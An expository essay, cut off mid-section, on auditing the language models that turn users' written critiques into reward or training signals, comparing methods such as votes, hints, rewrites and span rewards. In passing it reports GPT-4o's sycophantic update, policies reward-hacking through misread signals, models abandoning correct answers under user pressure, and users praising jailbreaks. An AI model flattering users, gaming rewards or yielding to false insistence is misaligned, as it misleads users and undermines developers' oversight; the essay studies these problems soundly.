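# Auditing the Language Models That Turn Human Critiques into Training Signals

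## What the interpreter is and why it needs checking

People who use an AI system often tell it, in ordinary words, what is wrong with its answers, and developers would like to train the system on these critiques. A critique may be requested by the developer or come up in passing during a conversation, and the person who wrote it is its author. A training algorithm cannot use a critique directly because it requires a number to raise or a text to imitate. Developers therefore use a second language model, the interpreter, to turn the critique into such a number or text, which is called the training signal. If the interpreter gets a critique wrong, the system is still trained, but on something the author never meant.

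### The vocabulary of training

A large language model starts out as a program that continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. Developers turn such a program into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen material. In supervised fine-tuning, that material is a set of good answers, and the model learns to write text like them.

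In reinforcement learning, developers give a model a prompt and score the responses it writes. They then adjust the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

Such training takes more ratings than people can comfortably give, and the classic solution is a reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the outputs of OpenAI's models for 33,000. The researchers then trained a separate model to predict the rankings and used its output, a single number, as the reward. If people preferred answer y to answer y′ for the prompt x, the reward model is usually trained to lower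 −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is its score and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. This quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. Developers use reward models largely to save money. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that they still want the reward to reflect human preferences, but want to ask humans less often.

An LLM judge does a similar job without special training. A developer prompts a general-purpose language model to score an output or choose between two. The judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and a weighted sum of the answers gives a reward between 0 and 1. An LLM judge becomes an interpreter when the developer adds a person's critique to its prompt. The critique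 gives the judge more information, but the judge may misread it.

### Why developers use words as well as clicks

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are easy to collect, but they don't record users' reasons, so a thumbs-up for a correct answer looks the same as one for a pleasant falsehood. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and among several changes added a reward based on these clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it after three days. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held this behaviour in check, and notes that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

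Rankings are similarly limited. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) points out that each comparison between two outputs conveys little about what the person wanted, whereas a sentence can name the fault and the remedy. People also write such sentences unprompted. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, 26.51% of user messages retried a request with some kind of feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share of retries with feedback rose to 83.15%. GPT-4o classified the messages, so these figures already depend on one language model's interpretation of what users meant.

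The evidence that critiques help models repair faulty answers looks solid, but the size of the benefit with real users is much less certain. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) gave models faulty answers to repair, with and without a critique. On critiques from real conversations, a small model resolved the complaint in 53% of cases with the critique and 26% without it, while a larger model resolved 89% and 70%. But a language model judged whether each complaint was resolved, and on a sample of these cases it agreed only weakly with a human annotator, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on a second set of answers, in which another model had planted the errors and written simulated critiques. On that set, the small model's success rate was 42.7% without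 the critique and 77.9% with it.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports a similar result for reward models. Those that learned from an expert's full written comments held up much better during training than those that learned only from the expert's scores, though the expert was a large Claude model standing in for a human.

By contrast, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes user feedback as a noisy training signal. Training on it improved results on one conversational benchmark but not on a harder one, and a strong model that used the feedback to rewrite a weak model's answer did not necessarily do better than when it answered from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such results to the LLM judges, which in the researchers' own tests often preferred the answer that still had the fault. If they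 are right, the critiques contained useful information that a later model discarded. That would be a reason to check the models that handle critiques before giving up on using critiques for training.

### Why a model does the converting

Much of this work involves too much text for people to read. The company Cursor, for example, trains its coding assistant, Composer, on the reactions of people using it at work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle starts from billions of tokens (fragments of words) of user interactions, and that Cursor can ship an improved version as often as every five hours.

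Human reading is expensive even at a small scale. Scheurer and colleagues paid annotators to compare, criticise and rewrite summaries of Reddit posts. The data and human evaluations cost $40,000 for a training set of 5,000 posts, though each critique had to address only the most important shortcoming of one short summary. For harder material, few people may be competent to comment at all. Ye and Benton consider such a case, in which humans could still judge the outputs but the policy produces too many of them too quickly.

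The remaining reason is the form of everyday messages. As Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, these messages arrive without labels, scores or model answers, and their meaning depends on what came before. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The assistant answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The reply contains no explicit praise or criticism, but read with the question and answer, it is plainly a complaint about the three extra words. Before the reply can be used in training, something has to interpret it in context, and a language model can do that cheaply.

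### The chain, and one critique that goes through it

Let x be the prompt, y the policy's output and h the critique. The interpreter I takes these and returns a training signal:

s = I(x, y, h)

A training step then uses s to change the policy, and the updated policy answers the next user. The signal may be a score, a preferred answer, a rubric, a hint or a rewritten answer. In OpenClaw-RL (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system tested on simulated users, a judge votes +1, −1 or 0 on the policy's last action and also writes a hint if the user's reply contains a usable correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the policy as its own interpreter, having it review its answer with the user's reply added to the prompt. In either design, the author controls only h, and anything the interpreter leaves out of s never reaches training.

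Suppose a user asks for a summary of a medicine leaflet. The policy writes one, and the user replies, "Thanks for being so quick. But the dose limit is missing, and my mother needs large print." The user is thanking the policy for its speed. The missing dose limit is a serious fault for anybody who relied on the summary. The request for large print reflects one reader's needs.

An interpreter could mistake the thanks in this message for approval and score it +1. Training would then make summaries without a dose limit more likely. A keyword rule in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) already scores replies this way. It gives up to +1.0 for words such as "thanks" and −1.0 for words such as "incorrect" or "redo", so the leaflet critique would earn a positive score unless "missing" were on the negative list. A language model can make the same mistake. In *Learning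 through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a small interpreter for a study with simulated users. Its first version read "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own", a reaction to a failed attempt, as full praise, with a confidence above 0.9. That interpreter received only x and h, not y.

The interpreter could also reduce the critique to "be more complete", which is accurate but nearly useless. The policy can comply by adding storage advice and the manufacturer's address, and a judge that scores completeness may well reward the longer summary. The training signal no longer includes the missing dose limit, the one omission that could hurt somebody, and no later step can recover that information.

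A third misreading, "always use large print", keeps the detail but turns one reader's need into a rule for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same problem in real conversations, where a user might ask for a pasta recipe and later say it should be vegan. They had a language model pick out the critiques that held a usable lesson for every future user who asked the same question, and it picked only 47.9%. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of the model's decisions marked 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. If the model's sorting is roughly right, an interpreter that treats every critique as a general rule would be wrong about half the time on data like theirs.

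### What an audit of the interpreter asks

An audit of I takes x, y and h as given and assesses the fidelity of s, meaning how closely s matches what the author, on reflection, meant to convey. The leaflet user may have missed the dose limit in the last line of the summary, but an interpreter that passes the complaint on accurately has still done its job.

Even a perfect interpreter would not make people's judgments correct, consistent or representative, so checking those qualities requires a separate audit. Scheurer and colleagues ran a small one and found that, on a selection of comparisons, their annotators agreed with one another 70% of the time and with the researchers 81% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

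Auditing the policy means testing what it writes after training. These tests matter, but they do little to show the cause of a fault. A policy that leaves out dose limits may have learned to do so because the interpreter misread users' thanks, or it may have done so before it was trained on any critiques. A policy can also test well when its training signal was poor. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of trial users seemed to like the model; only some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI later wrote that it was "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

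The interpreter also needs direct checking because converting data into signal is one of the places where a policy can learn to cheat, by finding behaviour that earns reward without serving the user (Jackson and colleagues). A wrong score in a file of millions is easy to miss, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) warn in *Constitutional AI* that handing supervision to AI automates decisions and may well obscure them.

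Some developers already run a related check on models that grade outputs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two graders that penalised a policy for needless follow-up questions and for withholding content. The developers weighted each kind of flag by its precision, the share of those flags that human labels confirmed. An auditor can apply the same calculation to an interpreter's readings of critiques if someone supplies the labels.

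### A short history

The idea is recent. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) used just 100 samples of human feedback to bring a GPT-3 model to roughly human level at summarising text. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic removed human judgments of harmfulness from training. Instead, a model criticised and revised its own answers under some ten written principles, then chose between pairs of answers, and those choices trained a reward model. The researchers described this as distilling a language model's "interpretations" of the principles. In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues scaled the earlier method up to 5,000 samples and added a step in which a language model judged, yes or no, whether a rewritten summary had incorporated the critique. Human evaluators preferred the rewrite it picked to a random one 56% of the time, so it was only a weak check.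 Gunjal, Wang and colleagues introduced rubrics as a source of reward in July 2025 in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which tested them on medical and scientific questions, and Jin and colleagues used logs of real users' conversations that September. Cursor described its five-hour cycle in March 2026. That October, *Judging the Judges* (2026) summed up a line of earlier work as "converting a fuzzy preference target into a scalar reward". A month later Kongsilp had small models learn every night from their own daily work, in runs of up to a year of simulated days, and mainly varied the judge that decided which attempts were worth learning from.

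## The ways a critique becomes a training signal

A critique can reach training almost whole or as a single number. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange existing methods along this "compression spectrum". At one end, the policy trains with the full critique in its prompt. At the other, it receives one number for an entire answer, so very different complaints can produce the same score. For example, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, note that a redundant but correct answer and a compact one full of typos might both earn 0.8. The spectrum also includes rubrics merged from many people's critiques, reward models updated from an expert's comments, and small models trained to read users' reactions.

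Keeping more of the text doesn't necessarily make a method more faithful, because something still has to interpret that text. The leaflet critique is a fair test because each method treats its three parts differently: the thanks for speed, the missing dose limit and the request for large print.

### Rewriting the answer

An early approach was to turn the critique into a better answer and train the policy to write that. Scheurer and colleagues called their version Imitation Learning from Language Feedback. A model summarised a Reddit post x, and an annotator wrote a critique h of the summary y. A large GPT-3 model then read all three and wrote five new summaries. To choose among them, the researchers asked the same model whether each one incorporated the critique, yes or no, and compared the probabilities of the two replies:

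R = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The result depended on how they phrased the question, so they averaged it over five phrasings. The summary with the highest average, y\*, became the training target, and fine-tuning raised log π(y\* | x), where π(y\* | x) is the probability that the policy writes y\* when given x. The critique h doesn't appear in that expression, so the policy is trained on a post and a good summary of it, with no indication of what the annotator wanted changed.

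This worked fairly well by the standards of 2023. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on 5,000 examples to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned directly on human-written summaries. When the researchers used a reward model trained on human comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries, the first model's figure rose to 50.8%, roughly human level.

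The rewrites were less impressive at following the critiques. Crowd workers checked whether each one addressed the critique's most important point. The chosen rewrites did so 57.4% of the time, and randomly picked ones 49.6%. Rewrites by a model that had never seen the critique did so 30.8% of the time, presumably because some faults are obvious without it. If the training data resembled this validation set, more than four in ten training targets missed the annotator's main request.

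The selection step was also unreliable. In a separate test of overall quality, the longest rewrite beat a random one 65% of the time, more often than the model's choice did. An older technique picked the rewrite whose text most resembled the critique. It had worked when the researchers wrote the critiques themselves, often describing what the summary should include, but it did no better than chance on critiques from many annotators. An interpreter that works on critiques written in one group's style may therefore fail on another's.

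Stronger models can often improve an answer without help. Even so, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a critique increased the share of changes that improved the content and not just the style.

Rewriting helps with the leaflet because a new summary can include the missing dose limit. But a rewrite that follows the whole critique will also be in large type, and fine-tuning pairs it with the original request, in which the user never mentioned their mother. The policy would learn to use large type for anyone who wants a leaflet summarised.

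*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. A frozen copy of the model splits the critique into its smallest self-contained parts and sorts them by what each implies for the original task. A part can support a lasting change to the policy's default behaviour, a refinement that applies only under some condition, or no positive update. Ideally, the dose limit would go into the first group, the large print into the second and the thanks into the third. The sorting can also go wrong, but it produces labels that somebody can check.

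### Votes and hints

In OpenClaw-RL, the system by Wang and colleagues, the judge gives a vote and, where possible, a hint. It reads the policy's answer and whatever came next, such as a user's message or a software tool's output. The judge's prompt template has no slot for the original request. In the leaflet case, the judge would see the summary and the complaint but not the leaflet, so it couldn't check whether the leaflet gives a dose limit.

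The judge's instructions assign +1 for signs of success (the user says thanks or moves on to something else), −1 for failure (the user asks for the answer to be redone, corrected or modified) and 0 for an ambiguous reply. The leaflet critique contains both thanks and requests for changes. Because the instructions stress that a change request is negative feedback, −1 seems the most likely vote, and the dose limit justifies it. But if the user had asked only for large print, the vote would probably still be −1, even though the policy had no way of knowing about the mother.

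The system can collect several votes from the judge and use the majority. This helps with random error, but if the judge misreads a certain kind of message every time, more votes won't fix it. The researchers' experiments on general computer tasks used three votes for tasks on graphical interfaces and one for all others, so taking the majority often made no difference.

The judge also decides whether the reply contains information that could have improved the answer. If so, it writes a concrete hint of one to three sentences, such as "State the maximum daily dose given in the leaflet." If not, training uses only the vote. Wang and colleagues don't require a hint for every message because poor hints destabilise training.

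The policy then acts as its own teacher. The system takes the answer the policy has already written and, at each position i, computes the probabilities of possible next tokens twice, once with the original prompt x and once with the hint g added. For a possible token v, the difference is

Δ(v) = log π(v | x, g, y before i) − log π(v | x, y before i)

A positive difference means that the hint makes the token more likely, and training pushes the policy in that direction even when the hint is absent. The system limits Δ to a range, −1 to 1 in the experiments with simulated users, and gives more weight to tokens the policy already favours. The combined loss at each position is

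L = w₁ · L(vote) + w₂ · L(hint)

with both weights set to 1. The vote moves the whole answer up or down, while the hint acts on particular tokens.

Combining votes and hints worked better than using either alone, at least with simulated users. A language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a simple preference: no bold text or numbered lists, grading comments of at least 100 tokens, or warm phrases such as "well done!" With the combined loss, the policy took an average of 10.3 sessions before it satisfied a user's preference on the first try three times in a row, compared with 14.1 with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone. These preferences fit easily into a short hint, so the experiment provides little evidence about critiques that mix several kinds of complaint.

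#### How the system chooses a hint

The judge writes three candidate hints per reply, and the system selects one by a criterion called overlap. Let T(i) be the policy's four likeliest tokens at position i without a hint, and T(i, g) the four likeliest with hint g. The system picks the hint that maximises

O(g) = Σᵢ |T(i) ∩ T(i, g)|

Selection by overlap picks the hint that keeps as many of the policy's most likely tokens in place as possible. This is meant to keep training stable, since updates can become extreme if the hinted model gives high probability to tokens that the unhinted policy almost never writes. The choice of hint made a clear difference in tests with simulated users. With a larger policy, selection by overlap needed 12.5 sessions on average, while random selection needed 16.1, which was no better than using votes alone (15.8).

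Wang and colleagues expect overlap to favour good hints as well as safe ones. They think a vague or off-target hint pulls the teacher far from the student, whereas a precise one keeps the two close on the tokens that matter. That may often be true, but the formula suggests a risk. This is an inference, since their experiments don't address it. O(g) doesn't include the critique, and a hint that changed nothing would get the highest possible overlap. If the candidates were "State the maximum daily dose" and "Be a little more thorough", the second could easily be chosen because it disturbs the policy's predictions less. An important correction usually asks for something the policy was unlikely to write, so the criterion may favour stability over fidelity to the critique when fidelity matters most.

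The loss is similarly limited because, by default, it covers only the policy's four most likely tokens at each position. A missing sentence about the dose can gain probability directly only where its next token is already among those four.

#### What the teacher gets to read

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) varies the text that the self-teacher receives. Kara and Ersoy trained a problem-solving model on feedback from a second, frozen model. Critiques that followed the solver's reasoning step by step beat a plain right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 percentage points, and beat showing the teacher a reference solution by 5.27 points. The step-by-step critiques changed the probabilities mainly where the reasoning had failed. Everyday human complaints are rarely as well organised as these model-written critiques.

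The design in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) is attractive for auditing because its teacher receives the user's next message verbatim, along with a feedback category and a generated explanation. If the explanation omits a dose limit that the user mentioned, the teacher still has it in the message. A reviewer can also compare the category and explanation with the message.

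### Rewards for particular words

A vote of −1 penalises the whole leaflet summary, including the parts that were right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, try to attach the complaint to the words that caused it. GPT-4o reads a prompt and an answer, writes a critique, and quotes the passages, or spans, that the critique identifies as good or poor. Every token in a good span gets a reward δ of +1, every token in a poor span gets −1, and the rest get 0. Training then follows the sum

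Σₜ δₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y before t)

where ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes a token more likely. A positive δ moves the policy in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way.

The researchers train a smaller model to imitate GPT-4o's critiques and markings. During the final training, the smaller model, rather than GPT-4o, marks the policy's new answers, so there are two layers of interpretation. In the main experiments, no person wrote any of the critiques.

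The method has difficulty with omissions, as one of the researchers' own examples shows. The critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear that a manuscript may be rejected. The spans marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which appear in the summary but aren't mentioned in the critique. Training on these marks would discourage the two phrases without encouraging any mention of the fear.

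The leaflet critique would have the same problem. The summary does not mention a dose limit, so the interpreter has no words to mark for that complaint. It can leave the complaint out, or it can wrongly mark something nearby, perhaps a correct sentence about when to take the tablets. The second option could make the next summary worse. The request for large print has no natural passage to mark either, because it concerns how every word looks.

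The quality checks don't rule this out. Fewer than 2.5% of the spans failed to match the text of the answer, but a span can match exactly and still be the wrong one to blame. Human agreement with the markings was more reassuring, at 82% to 94% across three datasets. The smaller model was less reliable at imitating GPT-4o. On summaries, it found 43% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor, and only 58% of the tokens it marked as poor matched GPT-4o's. The researchers argue that such precision matters more than coverage because a reward with the wrong sign corrupts the update, while a missing reward only makes it sparser. By that standard 58% is not high, though some of the mismatches may involve tokens that GPT-4o had left neutral.

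Even so, Text2Grad did well on the usual benchmarks. On the Reddit data that Scheurer and colleagues had collected, it scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording follows a human-written reference. Training with a single reward per answer scored 0.262, and the older rewriting method scored 0.259. A variant that used human critiques instead of GPT-4o's scored 0.286. The summaries became more like the references, but nobody checked whether the summaries fixed the problems described in the critiques.

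Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They argue that a method still reduces the text to numerical signals much like those of ordinary reinforcement learning, no matter how finely it divides the reward.

### Training on the critique itself

Luo and colleagues' alternative is to leave the critique as text and take the score out of the loss. The policy answers a question, and a critic comments on the answer. The researchers put the comment in front of the question and train the model to reproduce the answer that provoked it, by raising

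log π(y | x, h)

From many such examples, the model learns which answers go with which critiques. The researchers call the result a feedback-conditional policy. To get a good answer, they place a favourable critique h⁺ in front of a new question, and the policy writes something likely to deserve it. Ideally, its probabilities follow

π(y | x, h⁺) ∝ π₀(y | x) · p(h⁺ | x, y)

where π₀ is the model before training and p(h⁺ | x, y) is the chance that the critic would respond to y with that praise. In a further stage, the policy writes answers under favourable critiques, receives fresh comments on them and trains on those.

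The approach performed about as well as ordinary reward training, averaging 38.7% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks against 38.4% for a model trained on the critic's scores. The policy's accuracy also changed with the critique it was conditioned on. On one of the benchmarks, it got 68.5% right when conditioned on praise and 17.1% when conditioned on a scathing review.

But GPT-5-nano simulated all the feedback, and the researchers still used scores to prepare the data. They selected favourable critiques using a number the critic supplied with each comment. They also selected one correct and one incorrect answer per question, which required knowing which answers were correct. Accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.8% when GPT-5-nano imitated the looser, more realistic comments of ordinary users instead of those of professional reviewers.

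The experiment also revealed a distortion in answer length that no single misreading would explain. Some favourable critiques praised concise answers, so the policy wrote shorter ones. The critic approved them, and training on that approval made the answers even shorter. The researchers had to remove critiques about length to keep training stable.

For the leaflet, the training example would be the user's full complaint, including the thanks and the mention of the mother, followed by the faulty summary. The example contains no summary with a dose limit, so the policy has to infer from this complaint and others like it that a praiseworthy summary would include one.

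#### Learning from a second attempt

Song and colleagues let the policy respond to the critique before they train it. The policy writes a first answer y, reads a critique h and writes a second answer y′. Training then makes y′ more likely as a response to the original prompt alone, so that users get the improved answer without having to complain. A reward R determines how strongly to reinforce the second attempt:

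A = R(x, y′) − average R(x, y)

The average is over several first attempts at the same prompt. If the second attempt scores above that average, A is positive and the policy learns to write answers like y′. The researchers' other method trains the policy to predict the critique by adding the loss −log π(h | x, y) to ordinary reward training.

Both methods greatly improved performance on logic puzzles. Models trained with rewards alone solved 37.3% of one type, compared with 80.2% for those that also learned from second attempts and 88.0% for those that also learned to predict critiques. The gains on a standard mathematics test were modest, from 52.6% with rewards alone to 54.8% with second attempts and 56.7% with critique prediction. Results generally got worse when the researchers replaced the critiques, which were all written by a large Qwen model, with a bare statement that the answer was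 correct or incorrect, so the content of the critiques evidently mattered.

A program can check the answers to puzzles and mathematics problems, which offers some protection against a misread critique because a second attempt that follows bad advice usually earns no reward. A program can't check a leaflet summary this way, so an LLM judge would probably have to supply R, as it did in the researchers' creative-writing tests. The judge might score a second attempt that ignored the dose limit as highly as one that didn't. A successful second attempt would also bring back the problem with large print, since training attaches the revised summary to a request that didn't ask for large print.

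#### Does this remove the interpreter?

When the training signal s is simply the critique h, the policy being trained acts as the interpreter. There is no separate model to distort the critique, but the critique doesn't specify how the policy's probabilities should change. The policy itself has to connect "the dose limit is missing" with a different summary, and that interpretation is hidden inside it.

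The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues makes this especially clear. It resembles the hint method of OpenClaw-RL, except that the user's next message, o, takes the place of the hint. The training signal for each token is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y before i) / π(yᵢ | x, y before i)]

The researchers prove that, under idealised assumptions, the corresponding quantity for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. Some of those assumptions concern how the model conditions on the user's message, so the proof assumes much of what an audit of the interpreter would need to establish.

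Some evidence suggests that the model's reading is good enough to be useful. After training on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. A 4-billion-parameter model gained more on that test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard prompts. Benchmarks like these don't measure whether the model understood any particular user.

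When the interpreter is hidden, an auditor has no vote, hint or rewrite to compare with the critique. A hidden interpreter also changes whenever the policy does, so a check made before training may not hold afterwards. Tayal and colleagues also warn that a model trained with critiques in its prompt may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when they are wrong.

However, the hidden reading does leave traces. The values of Aᵢ show which tokens the user's message made less likely. In the exchange about whether water is wet, they penalise the unwanted words after "YES". An auditor could look for a similar pattern after the leaflet complaint, but an omission will be harder to see because the summary has no offending words. With a feedback-conditional policy, the auditor could put "the dose limit is missing" in front of new requests and count how many summaries lack a dose limit. Luo and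 colleagues did something similar with a critique that mentioned superfluous code, and 74.3% of the resulting answers contained code. A policy trained to predict critiques is easier to check because it can write the complaint it predicts, and an auditor can compare that with what people wrote.

### The routes compared

The methods that keep the most of an author's words tend to leave the least written evidence of how a model understood them.

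| Route | What reaches training | Information lost | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A new answer, paired with the original request | The critique, and whether a change was meant for one user or everyone | The critique beside the chosen and rejected rewrites |
| Vote | +1, −1 or 0 for the whole answer | The fault, the remedy and the reasons | The judge's instructions, reasoning and votes |
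| Hint | Changes in token probabilities caused by one to three sentences | Anything the judge leaves out, and possibly corrections that the policy finds unlikely | All the candidate hints and the system's choice |
| Span rewards | +1, −1 or 0 for each token | Missing content, and the reasons for each mark | The generated critique and the marked words |
| User's reply as the hint | Changes in token probabilities caused by the raw message | No words, but the policy's reading of them goes unrecorded | Token-by-token changes in probability |
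| Feedback-conditional policy | The critique, followed by the answer that provoked it | No words, but the policy must infer the remedy | Answers written under different critiques |
| Second attempt | A revised answer, weighted by a reward | The critique, and any improvement the reward overlooks | Both attempts, the critique and the reward |
| Predicting the critique | The critique, as text to predict | No words, but the effect on answers is indirect | The critiques that the policy predicts |

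## What counts as a faithful reading

To check a vote, hint or rewrite against a critique, an auditor has to know what a correct reading of the critique would be. It could be at least four things: the literal wording, what the author meant, what the author would say with full knowledge of the outcome, or whatever lesson would improve the policy. For a plain complaint such as "the dose limit is missing", all four are the same, which makes them easy to confuse.

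Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions for AI systems as a whole. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes between systems that do what a person instructs, what the person intends, what their behaviour reveals they prefer, and what they would want if they were rational and informed. But according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers rarely explicitly address even the difference between values and preferences.

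### Four hard cases

For each of these messages, at least one of the four candidates differs from the others.

| Message | Literal wording | What the author meant | With full knowledge | Lesson for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful, a medicine summary with no dose limit." | Praise | Complaint | Complaint | Include the limit |
| "That's wrong, the limit is ten tablets." (The leaflet gives eight, and so does the summary.) | Complaint | Complaint | No complaint | No change |
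| "Thanks, that's perfect." (The user hasn't noticed that the limit is missing.) | Praise | Praise | Complaint | Include the limit |
| "It should be vegan." (The user had asked for a pasta recipe.) | Request for a vegan recipe | The same | The same | No change for other users |

Models that misread irony usually take the words literally. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight language models with multiple-choice questions in English and Mandarin about what a speaker meant. On short scenarios written to test irony, literal readings made up more than 84% of the errors. The best model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, chose the intended meaning at least 95% of the time, while a model with 3 billion parameters did so 35% to 51% of the time. Small groups of native speakers scored 85% and 90% on the irony questions taken from television dialogue. Irony may therefore be a problem mainly for small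 interpreters, though multiple-choice questions are easier than real critiques because they include the right reading as an option.

In the mistaken complaint, the user means exactly what the words say but is wrong about the leaflet. A faithful reading records that the user thinks the limit is ten. Training the policy to agree would be dangerous, and language models do give way to this sort of insistence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer although the model had complete evidence for the right one. Accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Of the 468 questions that gpt-oss answered correctly without the pressure, it abstained on 34 and adopted the user's answer on 19 when pressured. These models were answering questions, not interpreting critiques, but an interpreter with the same weakness could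 pass a user's mistake on to training as a correction.

Users who thank a model because they can't see that it failed are sincere, but they would complain if they knew. In a human study in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), buyers' average rating of a shopping chatbot fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 after they learned whether the product met their requirements.

The user in the pasta example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues would still want a vegan recipe after dinner. The reading is wrong only when the policy applies it as a general rule and starts leaving the cheese out of everyone's pasta.

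A sincere and well-informed user can also be a bad guide for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examined requests that drew praise in LMSYS, a public collection of conversations. Many were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safety training, and the users praised it to encourage it to do harmful tasks. An interpreter that reports this praise is still reading the feedback accurately.

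### Why fidelity means the author's meaning

In the definition of fidelity, "on reflection" means that the author can reread the message and notice that it was badly put, but doesn't learn any new facts. The standard is therefore what the author meant, not what they would think if they knew more.

The informed view and the best lesson for the policy both depend on information that the author never supplied, such as the contents of the leaflet or the needs of other users. An interpreter may have some of this information. If it detects that the summary praised with "Thanks, that's perfect" omits the dose limit, it should report that the user is satisfied and, as its own finding, that the summary omits the limit and the user did not mention it. If it returns only a −1, an auditor can't tell whether it misread the thanks or overruled the user.

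Even if only the quality of the policy matters in the end, a developer has to understand a critique to weigh it properly as evidence about how to improve the policy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about those things but aren't themselves the proper target of alignment.

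### Five ways to get a critique wrong

A reading can miss the author's meaning in its direction, strength, content, scope or attribution (whose view it is).

Direction is whether the author is praising or blaming. Some messages do both, such as "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, which quotes this message from its data, found such mixtures in only 5 of 443 user messages and gave each one a single label according to a fixed order of priority. That is reasonable for counting messages, but a training signal made this way omits either the praise or the blame.

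Strength is how much the author cares. A vote limited to +1, −1 and 0 can't distinguish mild irritation from alarm about a missing dose limit. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* criticises training that treats feedback the same way whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

Content is what the praise or blame is about, and it is the part of the leaflet complaint that "be more complete" loses.

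The scope of a request includes how long it lasts and whom it concerns. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, sorts a user's corrections into those that apply to the current task, to one kind of situation, or for the long term. These categories cover only a single user, but training on a correction also requires deciding whether it should affect anyone else. Knowing that a correction is on topic isn't enough to decide how long it should last or whom it should affect. *PairPref* (2026) pairs situations in which a stored preference is on topic but should guide the answer in only one of them. A classifier that saw the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. Training on critiques can fail in the same way, and *RLVF* (2024) tested this with 100 pieces of feedback designed to apply only in some contexts. Its method, C3PO, substantially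 reduced the use of feedback where it didn't apply, though models also followed it slightly less where it did.

An interpreter makes an attribution error when it treats somebody else's opinion as the user's. If a user writes, "My sister finds the tone cold, but I like it", an interpreter that marks the tone down has used the sister's opinion instead of the user's.

*MemBubble* (2026), a test of how stored memories affect a model's answers, uses a similar checklist for notes about users. Its categories include a flipped attitude, the wrong object, someone else's view attributed to the user, and a one-off requirement recorded as a standing preference. In its example of the last error, a user asks once for a code snippet in ANSI C, and the note lists ANSI C as the user's preference for C examples. The checklist puts exaggerated strength and exaggerated generality in one category. Separating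 them seems better for training, because a finer scoring scale could correct a reading's strength without correcting its scope.

### A reading needs a theory of the speaker

Inferring meaning from wording requires assumptions about how people talk. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built two systems for interpreting feedback that differ almost only in those assumptions.

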